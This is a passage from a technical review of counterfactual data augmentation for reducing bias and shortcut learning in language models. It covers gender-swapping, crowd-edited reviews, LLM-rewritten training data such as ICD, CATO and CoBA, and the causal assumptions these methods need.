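When tested against sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, the method got about 90% of word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. But most words in a sentence don't need to change, and the method missed about a quarter of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it may change the gender of "ingeniero" but not "escritor", because it can't detect that both words refer to the same person.

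Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia sentences in four languages. Their method reduced the models' preference for stereotypical phrases by a factor of 2.5 on average, from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Simple swapping reduced it in some of the languages but not in all. It also taught the Spanish model bad grammar. After simple swapping, the model gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "el ingeniero bueno" (the good engineer). For the same phrase, the gap in log-probability between the correct male and female forms hardly moved, from 3.7 to 3.8, while the four-step method reduced it to 2.0. (The paper gives 6.2 for simple swapping, which doesn't match the probabilities in the same table.)

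For translation systems, *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) describes a workaround that swaps the words in the English sentence and has an existing system translate the result. This avoids the grammar problem, but the existing system was trained on the same biased data, so its translations may reintroduce some of the bias.

### Ten altered examples

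In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023), Thakur, Jain and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in an already trained BERT by fine-tuning it on only ten altered passages. They used BERT to predict hidden gendered words and chose the passages where the probabilities it gave the male and female options differed most. They replaced the gendered words with neutral ones, such as "they", or with phrases such as "he or she".

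This edit gives B a third value, "either", in every altered passage rather than balancing gender, so it is closer to do(B=b) than to a stochastic intervention. There was also more training than the number ten suggests, because ten passages from Wikipedia contained about 190 gendered words on average and the model went through them 30 times.

With the "he or she" version, BERT's preference for stereotypical answers fell from 60.3% to 59.4% on the StereoSet benchmark and from 57.3% to 54.6% on CrowS-Pairs. A score of 50% means no preference. BERT also became slightly worse at choosing meaningful words over meaningless ones (84.2% to 80.3%). These changes are small and come from only three training runs. The appendix gives 55.6% on CrowS-Pairs for what appears to be the same setup, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, which is larger than the improvement. Results were better when the passages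 came from StereoSet, but Thakur and colleagues seem to have tested those models on the same part of StereoSet that supplied the passages. The study therefore suggests that a few edits can shift a model's answers, but it is weak evidence that they remove a bias. Thakur and colleagues do not claim to have reduced bias in practical tasks.

### Paying people to reverse the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit texts to change the label instead. Their instructions were to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 film reviews, keep each text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of three stars to eight. Others added sarcasm or turned a fact into something the reviewer had only hoped for. For the inference dataset SNLI, workers revised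 either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, producing 6,664 new training pairs from 1,666 originals. The project cost $10,778.

The next table gives accuracy on film reviews for BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here uses only word frequencies.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
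|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The SVM trained on originals did no better than guessing on the revised reviews, and even training it on 19,000 originals helped little. It had learned to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Workers had no reason to edit such words, so in the combined data those words appeared equally often with both labels and lost their influence. Training on the combined data instead of the same number of originals lowered both models' accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than two points.

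The revised test set favours models trained on revisions, because the same workers wrote the revisions in both, so reviews from elsewhere are a fairer test. With equal amounts of training data, BERT trained on originals and revisions combined scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0% and 85.3% when trained on originals alone.

In the inference data, the revisions weakened the clues in the hypotheses. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 60.2% of SNLI right after training on 8,300 originals, but 44.0% after training on 8,300 originals and revisions combined. Accuracy fell because each original pair has two revisions that change only the premise, so the same hypothesis appears with all three labels.

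The edits fell short of a clean intervention in two ways. When two workers revised the same review, their edits overlapped by only about 25%, so there was no single counterfactual text. BERT could also tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. Workers revised both positive and negative reviews, so traces of editing do not predict the label by themselves. But a model could combine those traces with genre and learn to associate "horror" with a negative label in originals and a positive label in revisions.

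### Why the edits help

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small linear model to explain the results. A hidden common cause affects both B and a causal feature A, such as the words that express the opinion, and A alone determines Y. If a regression can measure A exactly, it gives B no weight. If it sees A with random noise of variance s, B becomes useful as a second source of information about A. With all other variances and effects set to 1, their formulas give

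weight on A = 3 / (3 + 2s), weight on B = s / (3 + 2s)

Without noise in A, the weights on A and B are 1 and 0. With s = 1, they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as s grows they approach 0 and 0.5. If s stays at 1, adding noise to B lowers the weight on B from 0.2 towards 0 and raises the weight on A from 0.6 towards 0.67.

Reviews don't contain this kind of random noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents a review's meaning imperfectly, which has a similar effect. Setting A from outside removes its link with the common cause, so B no longer helps predict A or the label. The paper also describes an anti-causal version, which intervenes on the label. The editor then simulates the result by writing the review that the opposite opinion would have produced.

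Under the model, if the words that workers edited behave like A and the rest behave like B, replacing the edited words with random ones should hurt performance most on data from other sources. Replacing the unedited words should hurt it less there, or even help. To test this, the researchers trained models on the original reviews with one group of words or the other replaced.

| Model | Words replaced | Change on film reviews | Change on Yelp |
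|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Edited by workers | −11 points | −28.7 points |
| SVM | Not edited | −10 points | +1.5 points |
| BERT | Edited by workers | −18.4 points | −31.4 points |
| BERT | Not edited | −16.1 points | −13.6 points |

The pattern fits the prediction, especially since most words in a review are unedited, so replacing them destroys more of the text. The pattern did not appear when the words were selected using attention weights or gradients instead of by people. But the benefit is mostly relative, because BERT still lost 13.6 points on Yelp when noise replaced the unedited words. Many of those words evidently help a model in ways the linear model leaves out. The inference experiments used pairs in which annotators had marked the words that justify the label. BERT also lost far less accuracy when noise replaced the unmarked words than when it replaced the marked ones, but that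 comparison is less fair because the selected pairs had at least ten marked words each and often fewer unmarked ones.

Kaushik and colleagues also compared the workers with four automatic systems, dating from 2017 to 2020, that reverse a text's sentiment. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 80.0% when trained on the originals alone and 83.3% with the workers' revisions added. Adding the systems' output instead lowered the score to between 61.8% and 78.4%.

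### Edits that cover too little

The gains on film reviews did not carry over to language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and revised pairs and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Training on the revised set gave no better results on MNLI, which draws on more varied sources. Adding revisions to the 1,700 originals did improve results, but adding ordinary pairs helped as much. One likely reason is that an edited copy repeats most of its original. The revised set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Since writing a new pair takes about as long as editing one, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

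Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identify a deeper problem, which is that edits may teach a model to ignore words that matter. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it. A worker can turn the hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, as "horror" did in the film reviews, so a model may learn to ignore it, even though changing "two" to "three" would also produce a contradiction.

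They prove in a linear model that editing only some of the relevant features, meaning those that determine the label, can be worse than editing nothing. When the relevant and spurious features are equally strong in total, they put the break-even point at edits that cover 77% of the relevant features' squared strength. If each edit moves a feature exactly to the other class's average, the break-even point in the same model is 50%. The precise threshold is therefore uncertain, and real texts have no such measure of strength.

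Their experiments show the same effect in RoBERTa. They sorted the workers' SNLI edits by type, trained the model on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of one type, and tested it on the other types. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Training data | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
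| Edits that replace words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Each of the three kinds of edit improved results on its own kind of test and worsened them on the other two. Replacing whole phrases, a broader kind of edit, gave better results across the tests. In a question-answering dataset, some kinds of edit also improved results on tests of other kinds. With the number of examples fixed at 1,400, mixing more kinds of edit also raised accuracy on MNLI. These results are therefore stronger evidence against narrow edits than against editing in general.

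The edits also strengthened a known bias, because hypotheses with a negation were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI pairs where the hypothesis has a negation but is not a contradiction, the model trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for the model trained on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues had found a similar drop on an existing test set in which every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true". Word overlap also became a stronger clue to entailment, but both models scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where that clue gives the wrong answer, which left little room to measure any further harm.

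The causal graph shows why reversing labels removed the correlation for "horror" but not for negation. Intervening on Y cuts the arrows into Y, which removes correlations due to a common cause, but it leaves the arrow from Y to B. In SNLI, that arrow is the source of the bias. When workers had to turn an entailment into a contradiction, they again relied on negation, and "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often in such hypotheses. Removing this correlation requires an edit that changes the negation and keeps the label, such as replacing "will not grow" with "will stay tiny".

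Joshi and He also found that the benefit of human edits shrank as data and models grew. On MNLI, the edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 training examples. With BERT, the two were nearly equal (60.2% against 59.7%), but with RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, the edited data was worse (70.0% against 73.8%). They suggested having language models generate more varied edits, which people would then label. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues used a language model to write looser revisions of film reviews, which in some settings made better training data than the hand-written ones.

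## How do language models carry out the intervention?

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers $10,778 for several thousand edited texts. A language model can edit a text for a fraction of a cent, and it can make edits that no word list could specify, such as rewriting a medical note in another doctor's style. Some researchers have the model change the biased feature B and keep the label Y, which is the intervention do(B=b) on a single text. Others have it change Y and keep B, as the crowd workers did.

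### The ICD pipeline

Sun and colleagues call their method information gain-guided causal intervention debiasing, or ICD. Its goal is a training set in which B carries no information about the label. It has six steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the original, biased data.
2. Use that model to find biased features, with a method called causal-guided active learning.
3. Calculate the smallest number of rewrites that would balance the feature.
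4. Prompt a language model to carry out do(B=b) on the chosen texts, changing the feature and keeping the meaning.
5. Check each rewrite, and try again up to three times if it fails.
6. Fine-tune on the altered dataset in the ordinary way.

Their example of step 4 replaces "remembering" with "cannot forget". This adds a negation but barely changes the meaning, so the label can stay.

Step 3 solves a linear programme for the number of texts with each label that should move from one value of B to another. Suppose an inference dataset has 300 pairs for each of the three labels, and the hypothesis contains a negation in 150 contradictions, 60 neutral pairs and 30 entailments. The solution with the fewest rewrites gives every label the middle count, 60. It takes 120 rewrites, which remove the negation from 90 contradictions and add one to 30 entailments.

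Three quarters of the rewritten pairs are contradictions and none are neutral, so the rewriter's style becomes a clue to the label. Rewriting some extra pairs without changing their negations would remove this clue.

### Finding the biased features

Step 2 comes from Du, Sun and colleagues (2024). *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* assumes that a text's meaning determines the right answer in every dataset, while the link between a biased feature and the answer varies from one dataset to another. If a model represents two texts in nearly the same way although their right answers differ, the representations must leave out part of the meaning, and a shared biased feature may explain their similarity.

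Let H be the list of numbers that represents a text in the model's last layer. Two examples i and j form a counter-example pair if

similarity(H_i, H_j) > τ and Y_i ≠ Y_j

where τ is a threshold. For example, take the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", and then with the premise "The actor was paid by the judge". The first pair is an entailment and the second isn't. If the model represents them almost identically, word overlap is a plausible reason.

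Three filters remove the less useful pairs. The model must get at least one of the two examples right, because otherwise it may have understood neither. It must give the right answer a low probability on the example it gets wrong, which suggests a strong bias. And it must give the same answer to both, which makes the bias easier to describe.

The method then groups the remaining pairs. For each pair, it averages the components of the two representations that nearly agree and sets the others to zero. About 15% of components meet the threshold for agreement. The method compresses the result to two numbers, which keep over 96% of the variation, and uses a clustering algorithm to look for dense groups. GPT-4 reads the pairs in each group and describes what they have in common. Active learning ordinarily means choosing the most informative examples for a person to label. Here GPT-4 takes that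 person's place and supplies a description instead of a label.

Du and colleagues used Llama 2-13B to recover several biases that other researchers had already reported. When the task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, these included the position, length and format of the answers. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, they recovered seven of the nine known types. On MNLI, they also found a feature they had not seen reported, speculative words such as "perhaps" in the hypothesis.

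A description from GPT-4 is only a hypothesis about what the model relies on. The model may confuse two sentences because it can't parse the passive, not because it uses a shortcut. The method also doesn't alter the feature to see whether the prediction changes. One pattern it found in the chatbot data was the presence of specific details, which may well make an answer better, in which case it isn't a biased feature.

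Du and colleagues raised accuracy without retraining by telling the model in the prompt that these patterns are irrelevant. Llama 2-13B went from 52.9% to 55.5% on HANS, a test on which the word-overlap shortcut is wrong half the time. When the prompt included examples on which the bias leads to a wrong answer, the model scored 59.3%, compared with 53.1% with ordinary examples, but its MNLI score fell from 66.1% to 64.1%. GPT-4 also improved on HANS when told about the patterns found with Llama 2 (65.1% to 67.8%), but it got worse on BBQ (90.7% to 87.0%). Sun and colleagues argue that suppressing biases through the prompt is not enough, so ICD uses the same discoveries to decide what to rewrite in the training data.

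### What ICD achieved

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on a mixture of tasks, including 10,000 MNLI pairs. The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on the rewritten data.

| Test | What it contains | Ordinary fine-tuning | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Inference pairs like those in the training data | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| SNLI | Inference pairs from another dataset | 71.2% | 75.2% |
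| HANS | Inference pairs with high word overlap | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| PAWS | Sentence pairs that share most words but may differ in meaning | 62.2% | 65.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 44.7% | 52.8% |

The scores rise on the four tests that differ from the training data and fall slightly on MNLI. A model that no longer relies on a shortcut should show this pattern, because the shortcut still works on the MNLI test. Most of the gains are modest, and 72.3% on HANS is still far from a solution, since guessing gives 50%. HANS scores also vary with the random seed used in training. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, the standard deviation over three runs was 1.4 points for an ordinary RoBERTa and 4.4 points for their best debiased BERT.

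A more serious problem is that Sun and colleagues report no control in which the same model rewrites the same number of texts without changing B. Rewriting adds vocabulary and sentence structures, and it passes on some of what the rewriting model learned about good prose. Either effect might improve performance on unfamiliar data. One baseline, Razor, also has a language model rewrite texts, but it edits suspected shortcuts too, so it can't serve as the control. The results support ICD as a complete procedure, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from balancing B.

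The experiments also address only one biased feature per task. The green cross in Schrouff and colleagues' digit images showed that a model may switch to another shortcut that nobody has balanced. Sun and colleagues applied ICD to a second model, Gemma 2-9B, so the method isn't specific to Llama. Both models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Notes as another caregiver would have written them

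The second system, CATO (causal-structure driven augmentations for text out-of-distribution generalization), was developed by Feder, Wald and colleagues before ICD and starts from a feature that is already known. It is mainly applied to hospital notes, where B is the caregiver who wrote the note and Y is, for example, the patient's condition. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to recognise a writing style instead of an illness. To prevent this, CATO adds versions of each note to the training data, written as other caregivers would have written it.

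A language model that imitates a caregiver's notes may add details that don't apply to the patient. For example, if a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the imitation may add a blood pressure reading to the record of a patient who never had high blood pressure. CATO therefore uses other information about the patients, such as medications and laboratory results, to find cases that are similar except for the caregiver. Whether this recovers the true counterfactual depends on assumptions about what else influenced the notes.

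For the clinical experiments, Feder, Wald and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method economists developed to estimate the effect of a policy. They compare an earlier progress note with the summary written when the patient leaves the hospital:

1. Take a patient i, and find a similar patient j who had the same caregiver at first but whose discharge summary came from caregiver b.
2. Turn all the notes into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content and style.
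3. Subtract j's progress note from j's discharge summary. The difference represents what changes when b writes the summary for a patient of this kind.
4. Add this difference to i's progress note.

In symbols, with m for the information used in matching,

x_i(b) = x_i,before + ρ(b, m), where ρ(b, m) = x_j − x_j,before

This example uses vectors with two components, though real ones have hundreds. If j's progress note is (1.2, 1.8) and j's discharge summary is (2.0, 1.5), the difference is (0.8, −0.3). If i's progress note is (1.0, 2.0), adding that difference gives (1.8, 1.7) as the estimate of i's discharge summary as b would have written it.

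The result is a vector, not readable text. The language model turns real notes into vectors but doesn't write new notes. CATO's main clinical results therefore support counterfactual augmentation in general, but provide little evidence for rewriting by a language model.

Feder, Wald and colleagues trained a medical version of BERT on MIMIC-III, about two million notes from one Boston hospital, and tested it on notes from elsewhere. In recognising medical conditions, CATO raised precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of true cases it detects) by more than 8. It beat reweighting and three other methods for training robust models. It also did best at dividing notes from other hospitals into sections. Its advantage was smaller in finding personal information left in notes after the removal of names and addresses. The scores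 below are F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Training method | Notes from the same hospital | Notes from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Naive augmentation | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| CATO | 79.7 | 71.9 |

Naive augmentation asks a language model for more examples without any matching. Of these four methods, it did best at the original hospital and worst at the others. In the other two tasks it again did best at the original hospital, but on notes from elsewhere it did worse than CATO, reweighting and the other methods for training robust models. Extra generated text evidently can help a model on familiar data without making it less dependent on the caregiver's style. The ICD experiments lack this kind of comparison, although CATO's augmented examples came from a different process and so differ from the naive ones in more than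 their treatment of B.

### Restaurant reviews

A second version of CATO uses a language model to rewrite texts. Feder, Wald and colleagues tested it on short restaurant reviews, where Y is whether the overall rating is good or bad and B is whether the review mentions the food. They selected reviews so that B and Y had a correlation of 0.72 in the training data that did not hold in the test data. For each review, they found others with similar ratings but the opposite value of B, and prompted GPT-4 to rewrite the review to match them.

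| Training data | Rewrites added | Accuracy, original dataset | Accuracy, after the spurious correlation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighted reviews | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive augmentation | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Conditional augmentation | 926 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO | 2,537 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

For naive augmentation, GPT-4 rewrote a review in the style of another chosen at random. The drop to 0.80 on the original dataset suggests that some rewrites picked up the other review's opinion, which made their labels wrong. For conditional augmentation, the two reviews had the same overall rating and the same ratings for food, service, noise and ambiance. Conditional augmentation is therefore the more useful comparison, since its rewrites should not reverse the opinion or add or remove a mention of food.

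Conditional augmentation raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.70 in Feder, Wald and colleagues' own table, although they write that it doesn't improve performance because it effectively adds no new data. More than half of CATO's 11-point gain therefore appeared without any deliberate change to B. The other 5 points may come from the intervention, but CATO also had nearly three times as many rewrites, and an equal number would have made the comparison fairer.

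The prompt leaves some doubt about what GPT-4 changed. In the version that Feder, Wald and colleagues print, GPT-4 receives two reviews with their ratings and an instruction to rewrite the first so that it has the same scores as the second. The prompt contains no instruction to add or remove a mention of food. If the two reviews differ in their scores for service or noise, GPT-4 may change those opinions too.

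The classifier in this experiment was a logistic regression on word counts, one of the simplest text classifiers in use. It ignores word order, so it makes the same prediction for "the food was not good" as for any other sentence with the same words. The table therefore provides little evidence of how a language model would respond to the same data. Feder, Wald and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite the reviews, but they did not retrain a model like GPT-4 on the rewritten reviews.

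The simulations suggest that reweighting might be the better choice when the training set is large and the counterfactuals are badly corrupted. With few examples, reweighting did worse than even badly corrupted counterfactuals. As the training set grew, reweighting kept improving while the methods that used corrupted counterfactuals levelled off, and it eventually overtook the most corrupted version. The highest accuracy any of these methods reached was 84.9%, with about 2,000 examples, compared with 93.4% for a classifier given only the B-free part of the data.

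### Editing statements instead of words

In *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini first breaks each text into semantic triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. For example, "I love this restaurant" becomes (I, love, this restaurant). The model then alters some of the triples and writes a new text from the whole set.

To decide which triples to alter, Jin and colleagues train five classifiers on the original data and find the five words that matter most to each classifier's prediction. Words that matter to a majority of the classifiers count as "principal", and those that matter only to a minority count as spurious. GPT-4o-mini changes the triples with principal words so that the text gets a different label, and leaves those with spurious words alone. CoBA therefore intervenes on the label and keeps B, rather than implementing do(B=b). Kaushik and colleagues'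 crowd workers did the same, but CoBA allows much looser edits. In one film review, it turned a lukewarm verdict into praise and kept the complaint that the timeline was "screwed up", which the human editor had corrected.

The voting rule works only if different models learn different shortcuts, but McCoy and colleagues found that word overlap misled all four of their models. If all five of CoBA's classifiers have learned that "nobody" signals a contradiction, the vote will select "nobody" as a principal word. CoBA will then change it together with the label, so the correlation will survive in the augmented data. Users can add known spurious words by hand, but then the discovery is no longer automatic.

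Jin and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB film reviews with several versions of the added texts. Their experiments show how much the rewriting alone may contribute.

| Texts added to the original reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Rebuilt from the triples "without any modifications" | 94.9% |
| With triples in a new order | 95.7% |
| With gendered words changed | 92.9% |
| With both changes (full CoBA) | 95.4% |

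If the second row's description is literal, taking texts apart and rewriting them accounts for 3.4 of CoBA's 3.9 points. But the table varies only the order of the triples and the gendered words, so the texts in that row may still have reversed labels. Either way, the test reviews come from the same collection as the training reviews, so a higher score on them doesn't show that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

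The same caution applies to natural language inference. With CoBA's texts, BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 82.4% to 91.1%, which is higher than the roughly 87% that the stronger RoBERTa gets in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments. Removing a shortcut would normally lower accuracy on MNLI a little, as it did with ICD, so this gain probably did not come from removing a bias.

A fairer test uses the reviews whose sentiment crowd workers had reversed. Jin and colleagues report that CoBA raised the score on these from 52.3% to 87.2%, but the starting point is strangely low. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 88.3% on their revised reviews after training on 19,000 unedited ones, so CoBA's result is no better than ordinary training had already achieved.

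Jin and colleagues also compared CoBA with AugGPT, which uses a language model to paraphrase texts without targeting any bias. For a model trained on IMDB and tested on another set of film reviews, the two methods scored nearly the same (83.2 and 83.0). Guessing would score 50, and the model scored 63.2 without added texts. CoBA did somewhat better on Yelp reviews (74.0 against 71.6). Most of the benefit on new data therefore seems to come from varied wording.

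The results on gender are closer to a test of an intervention on B, because CoBA deliberately replaces gendered words. After further training on IMDB and the altered reviews, BERT's preference for stereotypical answers was 51.4% on StereoSet and 52.0% on CrowS-Pairs, where 50% means no preference. After further training on IMDB alone, it was 58.6% and 59.7%. The extra training on film reviews therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the rewriting itself could still be the cause, rather than the change in gendered words.

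### Later variations

Several more recent systems also use a language model to rewrite texts, but change what it edits or how they use the results. Ravuru and Srivastava (August 2026) use the edits to test a model rather than train it. For each suspected feature, a short program checks whether a text contains it. GPT-4o removes the feature, the program checks that it is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still holds. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets an explanation and the history of its earlier attempts. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right label.

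This procedure confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten suspicious patterns in MNLI and RoBERTa on six. Causal-guided active learning doesn't include such a check. However, when a text contains several confirmed patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect of any one of them may be too large. Ravuru and Srivastava then debias the model by reweighting groups of the original texts. A faulty edit can lead them to correct for the wrong feature, but it never enters the training set.

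*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) is closer to do(B=b) and intervenes on many features at once. For MNLI, it uses seven kinds of variant meant to keep the label, such as versions with more or less word overlap, different negations, added irrelevant context or a switch between active and passive. It discards variants whose label has changed and uses the rest to train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger one. Covering many features reduces the risk that a model will replace one shortcut with another, but each added kind of variant gives the rewriter another instruction it can get wrong.

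*C2PO* (2025) intervenes on the reasoning instead of the text. For each question, a language model first writes a chain of reasoning that ignores the biased feature. It then rewrites the chain to use that feature, for example by assuming that a doctor is male. The resulting dataset has 15,388 questions, each with an unbiased and a biased chain. A model can learn from the contrast between the two chains which kind of reasoning to avoid. Because B is not a property of the input in this method, balancing it across labels has no direct equivalent.

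Whether edits help can depend on their quality. *Macro* (2026) used Gemma 3-12B to write edits that change the label, and added them to two multilingual text classification datasets. Only the edits from its own method improved accuracy on both datasets, while those from an older method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. Fine-tuning on the original data had already produced most of the improvement over the untrained model. Because the test data also came from the same datasets, these results measure how useful the edits are as extra data more than how well they reduce bias.

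### Small models and large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models that were small or old when the researchers used them. The main experiments in CoBA and in Ravuru and Srivastava's paper train classifiers of roughly BERT's size, and ICD's largest model has 9 billion parameters. Neither these three papers nor CATO reports results for a current leading model retrained on the altered data. The models that rewrote the data, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, have since had several generations of successors, which should follow an instruction to change one feature more reliably.

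A better model may gain less from debiasing. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, the best debiasing method raised BERT's score on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, but RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, started at 74.5% and rose only to 78.6%. Joshi and He had seen a similar decline in the benefit of human edits. But the trend doesn't hold for every bias. On CivilComments, where mentions of social groups correlate with toxicity, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was lower than BERT's before debiasing (55.7% against 59.0%), and it gained more, reaching 72.1% against BERT's 71.8%. More pre-training can teach a model enough grammar to rely less on word overlap, but it doesn't teach the model that a link between a group's name and toxic comments is an accident of the dataset.

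## When can a model's rewrite stand in for the true counterfactual?

A rewritten text can read well, keep its label and have the intended value of B, but still differ from the counterfactual text X(b). Researchers can't compare the two, because each author wrote only one version. Treating a rewrite as X(b) therefore means assuming that the change to B is well defined, that no hidden factor influences both B and the text, that the data contain the relevant cases, and that the edit preserves the content that bears on the label.

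### A change with a definite meaning

Sun and colleagues want their rewrites to change B and preserve the rest of the meaning, but they concede in a footnote that this is impossible for fame. In their example, the answers in a question-answering dataset are all famous people, and the rewriter replaces one with a less-known person, Morgan Moses. This also changes the correct answer, Y. The rewriter could instead keep the person and invent a less successful career, but that would change the facts. Nothing in the data makes either edit the true counterfactual. This may not matter for balancing a dataset, but the rewrite is then a new example rather than another version of the old one.

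In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that every edit of a text has a milder form of this problem, because a variable can reach a language model only through words. An editor can change a patient from male to female by replacing the word "male", the pronouns or the name. The effect of gender has a single value only if all these edits have the same effect, a condition that statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance.

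Yang, Levy and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. The first figure alone is therefore no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Gender could still have an effect, since gender swaps might shift the answers in a consistent direction while paraphrases shift them in both directions. When the researchers tested for direction in a different task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies, they found a clear gender bias.

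One way around the problem is to define the intervention as the edit itself. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach to questions such as whether angrier posts get more attention. The intervention is whatever a given language model does to a post when a given prompt asks for more anger. The effect of that edit is well defined, but it may not be the effect of anger because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have changed something else too.

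### Hidden common causes

In CATO, the system that imitates how other caregivers would have written a hospital note, B is the caregiver. Let M be other recorded information about the patient, such as medications and laboratory results. Feder, Wald and colleagues assume that

X(b) is independent of B, given M.

This condition is called strong ignorability. It means that among patients with the same M, the note that caregiver b would write has nothing to do with who actually wrote the note. The distribution of counterfactual notes is then identifiable:

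P(X(b)) = Σ_m P(X(b) | M=m) · P(M=m) = Σ_m P(X | B=b, M=m) · P(M=m)

The first step only groups the patients by M. The second uses the assumption, which lets the notes b wrote stand in for the notes b would have written about similar patients. The result is the back-door formula again, with the text as the outcome.

The invented blood-pressure readings are an example of what goes wrong without M. Suppose that 30% of all patients have high blood pressure, that 80% of caregiver b's patients do, and that b always records it. A rewriter given only b's notes may treat a high reading as part of b's style and add one to 80% of its rewrites. The formula gives a rate of 1 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.70 = 0.30. A rewriter that is also given each patient's blood pressure will match this rate and put the readings in the right notes. M must also include the label, here the diagnosis, because otherwise the rewriter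 would copy the symptoms of b's usual patients into everyone else's notes.

The assumption fails if M leaves out something that affects both which caregiver a patient gets and what the notes say. For example, the hospital might send frail patients to b but have no record of frailty. Caregiver b's notes would then often mention walking aids, and the rewriter will treat this as b's writing habit and add walking aids to notes about patients who don't need them. More notes of the same kind would not expose the error, because they would look the same if b simply liked to write about walking aids.

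### Cases that never occur

The formula also requires notes by b about patients of every type m. Feder, Wald and colleagues state this positivity condition as P(m) > 0, which is too weak because it only requires that patients of type m exist. The condition should be P(B=b | M=m) > 0, because b must also sometimes treat them. If b is a paediatrician, the data contain no note by b about a 70-year-old with a stroke. A language model will write one on request, but we can't use the data to check whether it is right.

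Positivity and ignorability are hard to satisfy together. Adding facts to M makes a hidden common cause less likely, but it leaves fewer notes for each combination of facts and professional. MIMIC-III, the hospital data that CATO learns from, covers 49,785 admissions and 3,500 healthcare professionals. Ten yes-or-no facts would divide the patients into 1,024 types, giving about 3.6 million combinations of type and professional, most of which can't occur even once. Feder, Wald and colleagues therefore match patients who are similar instead of identical, and generate the missing notes from existing ones. Any information missing from the data then has to come from the choice of matches or from the language model.

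### Content that has to survive the edit

The worst-case guarantee for balanced data assumes that X*, the B-free part that carries the information about the label, can be recovered from the text. A rewriter must also leave X* intact. In the restaurant reviews, B is whether a review mentions the food. Deleting the mention of food from "The soup was cold, but the waiter was charming" turns a mixed review into praise, so the old rating no longer fits.

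Adding a mention of food is difficult for another reason. A review that only praises the waiter contains no information about what its author thought of the meal, so the rewriter has to invent an opinion or find one elsewhere. CATO can use the separate food ratings that come with these reviews. Hospital notes can have similar gaps. A terse caregiver may write only "chest pain" where a thorough one would have added that it spread to the left arm. The thorough note contains evidence about the diagnosis that even a perfect editor could not recover from the terse one, so the label-relevant content differs between the two values of B.

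### The right distribution and the right text

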